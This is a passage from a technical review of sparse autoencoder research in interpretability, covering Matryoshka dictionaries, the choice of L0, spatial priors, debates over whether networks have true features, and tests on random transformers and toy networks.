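Bussmann and colleagues compared the nested dictionary with a BatchTopK autoencoder, which keeps the largest strengths across a batch of inputs and so fixes only the average number of active features per input. On Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 40, the nested dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed one unit per first letter on average, compared with three. But it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

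However, the inner dictionaries are prone to hedging because they are small. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso improved the balance between absorption and hedging by changing how much each dictionary counted in the loss, but some of both remained.

Tests with known features have given conflicting results for Matryoshka autoencoders. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka autoencoders recovered features best on *SynthSAEBench*, whose artificial data includes correlations and hierarchies, though no type did so perfectly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that they did worst of four types on the same benchmark. Their similarity scores between true and learned features were 0.31 with 20 active features and 0.38 with 100, compared with 0.64 and 0.83 for TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw Matryoshka autoencoders lose accuracy at low L0, apparently because units died,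 but that would hardly explain the low score with 100 active features. The two tests used different scores, and it is not clear which ranking would hold for a language model.

### Setting L0 too low

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that there is a correct value for L0, and that an autoencoder with a lower L0 learns the wrong features. Researchers usually treat the choice as a preference between a simpler code at lower values and better reconstruction at higher ones.

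Their smallest experiment had five features at right angles in a 20-dimensional space. Each was active 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. Feature 0 had a correlation of +0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. The researchers then started another autoencoder at this correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away, and the units for the other four features each picked up some of feature 0. With a correlation of −0.4, they picked up a negative amount of feature 0. The mixing grew as L0 fell further, and below 1.7 the units barely resembled the true features.

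A simpler case shows why. Suppose two features at right angles have strength 1, and only one unit may be active at a time. If the direction of unit 1 is tilted by an angle θ from feature 1 towards feature 2, the squared error rises by sin²θ when feature 1 is active alone and falls by sin 2θ when both features are active. At 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, the rise is 0.01 and the fall is 0.20. If the features ever occur together, a small enough tilt lowers the average error, so the correct directions are not a local minimum of the loss. This calculation leaves out the offsets, which can make up for the average contribution of missing features. That may be why the mixing disappeared in the five-feature experiment when the correlation was zero.

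The same thing happened with 50 features and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, every unit was wrong to some extent, but the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one with the correct features. Researchers often compare autoencoders by their reconstruction error at a given L0, so here they would have rejected the correct dictionary. At an L0 of 18, which was too high, many units were still correct. Starting high and lowering L0 to 11 during training gave the correct features, while starting at 2 and raising it did not.

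The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proposed an indirect way to look for it. If units mix in parts of the same features, their directions should overlap more. They trained autoencoders at many values of L0 and calculated the average of |cos(*d*ᵢ, *d*ⱼ)| over all pairs of directions. On the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0.

On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few units also did best at an L0 near 200, across more than 100 tasks. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so the researchers concluded that most are too sparse. In the first-letter experiments, however, the cleanest letter units in Gemma-2-2B appeared at lower values, with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. Those experiments covered only one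 kind of feature, and the right sparsity may vary between features. At an L0 of 750, some units seemed to be active too often and others not often enough.

The overlap measure is better at ruling out very low L0 values than at finding an exact one. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range of L0. Choosing L0 well also does not make up for a dictionary that is too small. With 25 units for the 50 artificial features, some mixing remained even at the best L0.

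### Correlations between neighbouring activations

Features can be correlated across neighbouring activations as well as within a single one. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) studies this in vision models, which divide an image into small patches and produce an activation for each. An autoencoder encodes each patch separately, although a patch of grass is usually next to more grass.

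The paper describes this as a hidden assumption about probability. Minimising reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty λR(S) is equivalent to finding the most probable codes when their prior probability is proportional to exp(−λR(S)). The penalty is a sum over patches, so the prior is a product over patches, which makes the patches independent under the prior. Shuffling the patches of an image would leave the loss unchanged. An L1 penalty is also a sum over features, so the prior makes the features within one activation independent too, but Mencattini and colleagues tested only the assumption about patches.

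They say it causes features to cover objects incompletely, leaving holes in the middle or assigning adjacent parts to different units. Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits each code into a smooth part, estimated from the surrounding patches, and a local part for details such as edges. Its loss penalises differences between the smooth codes of neighbouring patches.

On artificial images with known features, Spatial-SAE recovered them better than a standard autoencoder in 96% of matched comparisons on average. The images had the kind of spatial structure the method assumes, though the researchers did not generate them from exactly the same model. On DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, they compared the best unit for each type of object with a supervised classifier. The best TopK units reached 57.5% of the classifier's F1 score with standard training and 65.4% with the spatial version. The spatial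 version was worse at reconstruction, mainly in fine detail. The paper cites an argument that a similar assumption harms autoencoders for language models, but its remedy relies on neighbouring image patches usually showing the same thing, which is much less true of neighbouring words.

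## Is there one true set of features to recover?

When Henighan and Olah refer to "true features", they assume that a network has a definite set of them. In another note in the same Anthropic update, "Features as The Simplest Factorization", Bricken, Henighan, Olah and three colleagues admitted that they did not really know what a feature was. They proposed a definition and a test that might show whether real features exist.

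### The simplest factorisation

The six researchers also had a practical problem with dictionary learning, which requires choosing the size of the dictionary. A bad choice can miss features or split one true feature into several. They hoped to solve both problems by defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations", meaning the one that takes the least information to write down.

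To measure this, they sorted the entries of S and D into histograms with 100 bins, which gave a probability *p* for each value. They then added up the surprisal, −log *p*, of every entry:

total information = −Σ log *p*(entries of S) − Σ log *p*(entries of D)

A sparse code takes little information to describe because almost every entry is zero, and therefore predictable. A larger dictionary takes more information to describe, but it may allow a sparser code. The right dictionary size should best balance these two effects.

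The researchers tried this on artificial data by generating sparse codes with a known number of features, projecting them randomly into 32 dimensions, and running classical dictionary learning with many dictionary sizes and L1 penalties. When they plotted reconstruction error against total information, the solutions "bounced" at the true number of features. Dictionaries of that size had the best trade-off between error and information and the best MMCS. The team wrote that similar bounces in real data would be significant evidence that there are "real features" to find.

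In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported that they had not found a satisfactory information-based measure for language models. Total information generally did not track how sparse or interpretable the features were. A code with hundreds of active features could have lower total information than a much sparser one if it reconstructed the activations better. The team instead used a combination of manual inspection, feature frequencies, reconstruction loss and tests on toy models.

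In January 2024, Anthropic described another disappointing search, from the start of the project. The researchers had trained small networks, with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons, to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and then applied several dictionary learning algorithms to the activations. Many features were easy to interpret, and most digits had several, one for each way of drawing the digit. A feature for a style of "0" also raised the network's probability for the answer "0".

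The team had hoped for an "elbow" in the reconstruction error, a point after which extra features would hardly help, but found none. A low error required either about as many features as there were images or many active features per image. Apart from the matching effects on the output, there was "no clear sign" that these were true features and not just clusters of similar images.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, revived the idea in a different form. They compared only autoencoders with the same reconstruction error, which avoids the trade-off that had spoiled the 2023 measure. With *D* features in the dictionary and *B* bits for each strength, the code for one activation takes at most about

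L0 × (*B* + log₂ *D*)

bits, since each active feature needs a strength and a label. For a public GPT-2 autoencoder with an L0 of 65, 25,000 features and 7 bits per strength, this comes to 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 neuron values at the same precision would take 5,376.

On MNIST, the shortest description used features that looked like pen strokes. Wider, sparser autoencoders learned whole digits, and narrower ones learned small fragments. The 2023 team had wanted this kind of minimum, but Ayonrinde and colleagues trained on the images themselves rather than on a classifier's activations. Strokes may be the simplest parts of handwritten digits, but a network can classify them without using strokes. Anthropic's team saw only whole-digit templates in its classifier.

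### Evidence that features are real

True features could still exist even though the search for a bounce or an elbow failed. Bricken and colleagues had two other kinds of evidence. The first was universality, which means that similar features appear in different models. They trained two one-layer language models on the same data from different random starting weights, then trained an autoencoder on each. They matched each feature in the first model with the feature in the second whose strength correlated most with its own over about 41 million tokens. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. Features for Arabic script, Hebrew and DNA sequences all had counterparts with correlations above 0.9.

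The other evidence came from changing features and observing the model's output. Arabic script made up 81% of the tokens on which one feature was active, but only 0.13% of the training tokens. Switching that feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When the researchers fixed a feature at a high value, the model generated text that matched their interpretation of it. The autoencoder was trained only on activations, not on these effects, so they are good evidence that the features play a part in the model's computation.

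But neither result shows that the features are the right units. The two models learned from the same text, so their features could match because of patterns in that text. Features from a dictionary that is too coarse could also have predictable effects. In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the output is roughly linear, so a direction that merged ten narrower Arabic features would still make Arabic text more likely. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features, though they thought universality suggested that features have "some existence beyond individual models".

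### Feature splitting

The same study produced the best-known reason to doubt that there is one true set. An autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. One with 4,096 features had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. One with 16,384 features had many more. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

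Splitting can reveal real distinctions. For example, the digit feature predicted that the next token would not be a digit, because the model's tokeniser joins neighbouring digits into a single token. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an "idealized set" of features, which the model packs into tight clusters. A small dictionary would summarise each cluster, so the dictionary's exact size would matter less than the team had thought in May.

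Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger dictionaries approach one true set of features. They added features from a larger GPT-2 autoencoder to a smaller one. A feature that reduced the reconstruction error carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that increased it duplicated something already there. Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error. In one autoencoder, 657 of the 1,536 features were this different from all 768 in the next smaller one, which suggests that small dictionaries miss some features entirely as well as representing others more coarsely.

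Larger dictionaries had the opposite problem. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 features, on the 49,152 directions of a large autoencoder. It rebuilt each direction from about four parts on average. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

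The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts it found did not fully account for "Einstein". But many of the parts resembled features that a small autoencoder learned directly from GPT-2. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and advised researchers to choose a size that suits the task. They remained unsure whether such a list exists. Their evidence is limited to sparse autoencoders, and a different method might still find a more definite set of features.

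Description length offers one way to decide when to split, as Ayonrinde and colleagues showed with two on-or-off features, A and B. An autoencoder can give each its own unit, or it can have three units, for A alone, B alone and both together. The second choice always has the lower L0, so a sparsity penalty favours it. The information needed depends on how often the features coincide. If each is active 10% of the time:

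| How often A and B coincide | L0, two units | L0, three units | Bits, two units | Bits, three units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (chance) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The shortest description therefore splits the features only in the second case, when they are strongly correlated. But the rule depends only on the activations, so it could still be wrong about how a network uses A and B.

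### Composed and factored features

Leask and colleagues illustrated the problem with an example from Lewis Smith. A network might represent three colours and three shapes with six features, but a large autoencoder could learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Each coloured shape would then activate one feature instead of two.

Smith used the example in a 2024 critique of what he called the strong feature hypothesis. The weak version, which Smith thought had good evidence, is that networks represent some things as directions. The strong version is that everything a network computes consists of such directions, so a long enough list of interpretable features would describe the whole network. Finding more features supports the weak version but is much weaker evidence for the strong one.

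Smith also argued that a system's behaviour can depend on something it doesn't store as a feature. A chess program may choose a move because it has searched thousands of continuations, without any variable that represents the reason. Other variables may be real but hard to interpret from the input, such as a counter that tracks how many times a procedure has run. Finding an Arabic feature also does not explain how the network recognises Arabic. Researchers can still use autoencoders to look for particular features, but these points count against relying on a catalogue of features to be complete.

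A larger version of the coloured-shapes example shows why activations alone cannot settle which features a network uses. Suppose there are nine colours with directions *c*₁ to *c*₉, and nine shapes with directions *h*₁ to *h*₉. Three colours and three shapes are present at a time, each at strength 1. There are two ways to describe the activation:

- **Factored:** 18 features, one per colour or shape, of which 6 are active.
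- **Composed:** 81 features, one per pair, of which 3 × 3 = 9 are active.

If the direction for a pair is *cᵢ* + *hⱼ*, nine active pairs at strength ⅓ add up to

⅓ Σᵢ Σⱼ (*cᵢ* + *hⱼ*) = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ + *h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃

which is exactly what the six factored features give. An autoencoder that minimises L0 would choose the 18 factored features, since 6 is less than 9. But if only one colour and one shape were present at a time, the counts would be 2 and 1, and it would choose the 81 composed ones.

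In both cases, the network's later layers could handle colours and shapes separately, or they could respond differently to each of the 81 pairs. For example, if the directions are at right angles, a neuron that adds the readings for "blue" and "square" and subtracts 1½ is active only when both are present. The two networks would have identical activations at this layer, so no method that uses only those activations could tell them apart.

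Even the count of nine depends on the method. A one-step encoder that treats all pairs alike would activate all nine, but a search could rebuild the same activation from three, as (*c*₁ + *h*₁) + (*c*₂ + *h*₂) + (*c*₃ + *h*₃), which would make the composed dictionary the sparser one. The "true features" selected by sparsity can therefore depend on the solver, even for the same network.

True features could still exist under this argument, but researchers would have to look for them in what the network does with its activations. One approach is to train a sparse network to predict a layer's output from its input, so that the features have to account for a step of the computation. Anthropic's January 2024 update described this as an early experiment. The team found interpretable features this way but could not yet say whether they were better than those from ordinary autoencoders.

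### Autoencoders on random transformers

If interpretable features were a sign of what a network has learned, an untrained network should not have them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on the normal models and on three randomised versions:

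- the model with its original starting weights, before any training
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, left in place

As a control, they gave the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word looked different each time.

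For each autoencoder, a language model wrote explanations of 100 features and used them to judge which highlighted tokens in new examples activated the feature. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The randomised versions did worse on the smallest models.

A random network may simply pass on sparse structure that is already in the text. If the inputs factorise as A = SD, then multiplying them by any weight matrix W gives

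AW = S(DW)

The sparse code is the same, and only the dictionary has changed. Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that something similar can happen in a network with ReLUs, though they left open whether this explains the results for transformers. If it does, the features are real properties of the text that the activations contain but the network did not learn. A good explanation score would then be weak evidence that a feature is part of the network's own computation.

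Heap and colleagues acknowledged that the scores did not capture a real difference between the trained and randomised models, which defenders of autoencoders can point to. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, this spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the randomised models, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer. Such features are easy to explain, which may be why they scored so well.

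Bricken and colleagues also ran a random-weights control in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, and the team could make little sense of the others. Their main evidence, though, was that the trained model's features had sensible effects on its output, which an explanation score does not measure.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* raises a difficulty for that reply too, because its tests included an intervention. It left the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, the feature directions were random and fixed. In another, they had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, the restricted autoencoders came close to normal ones in interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and matched them when the researchers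 edited specific facts by changing features (0.73 compared with 0.72).

Some of these directions were less random than they sound. A cosine of 0.8 leaves training free to set 36% of a direction's squared length, which could be enough to point it towards something useful. Still, the result means good average scores, even on a causal test, do not show that an autoencoder has found the right directions.

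### Geometric recovery and causal effect

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), an audit published in July, checked features one at a time in a toy network whose true features were known. The network had to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions, and it represented 22 of the features well and dropped the other 10. Bal trained two TopK autoencoders on the network's activations, each with 128 units. The good one had 4 active units per input, and the deliberately poor one had 13.

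Bal counted a feature as recovered if some unit's direction had a cosine of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring the sign. The audit then presented each feature alone, switched off the matching unit and measured the effect on the network's output. If the unit was already inactive, Bal called the match causally inert.

The abstract states that up to 77% of recovered features were inert in the poor autoencoder. This figure is misleading. It refers to 17 of 22 best matches, but that autoencoder recovered only about a tenth of the features by the 0.90 standard, and Bal names just one of the 17 as having met it. A later run with stricter control over randomness gave different numbers:

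| Autoencoder | Recovered, of 22 | Recovered but inert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 active units | 22 | 2 (9%) |
| 13 active units | 18 | 3 (17%) |

All five inert matches occurred because the toy network had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions along one line. Features 1 and 8, for example, had a cosine of −0.9998. The good autoencoder learned a single unit for this pair. The unit was active whenever feature 1 was present but never for feature 8, because a ReLU removes negative values, yet it counted as a nearly perfect match for both. Forcing the unit to a negative value did produce feature 8 in the output, so the direction could be used to steer the network but not to detect the feature.

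A defender could fairly blame the measure for this, since a unit that points the wrong way has not recovered the feature. The MMCS score of Sharkey and his colleagues keeps the sign, so it would not have counted this match. The other 20 matches in the good autoencoder worked well. Across all its recovered features, switching off the matching unit typically changed the intended output about 134 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average. When a network has known, definite features, an autoencoder can find most of them, and a causal test can confirm that it has.

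Bal's attempt to repeat the audit on GPT-2 was much less conclusive. Bal used 83 concepts, such as astronomy and beekeeping, and estimated a direction for each from eight prompts about it and eight not about it. Only 7 concepts matched a unit in a published autoencoder, even with the required cosine similarity lowered to 0.5, and 1 of those matches was inert. One unit was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

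The autoencoder may have lacked separate features for these subjects, but Bal acknowledged that the estimated directions could also have been wrong. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the features of a trained network are usually unknown. An audit of a language model therefore has to start from a guess at what its features are, and a match may fail because the guess is wrong.
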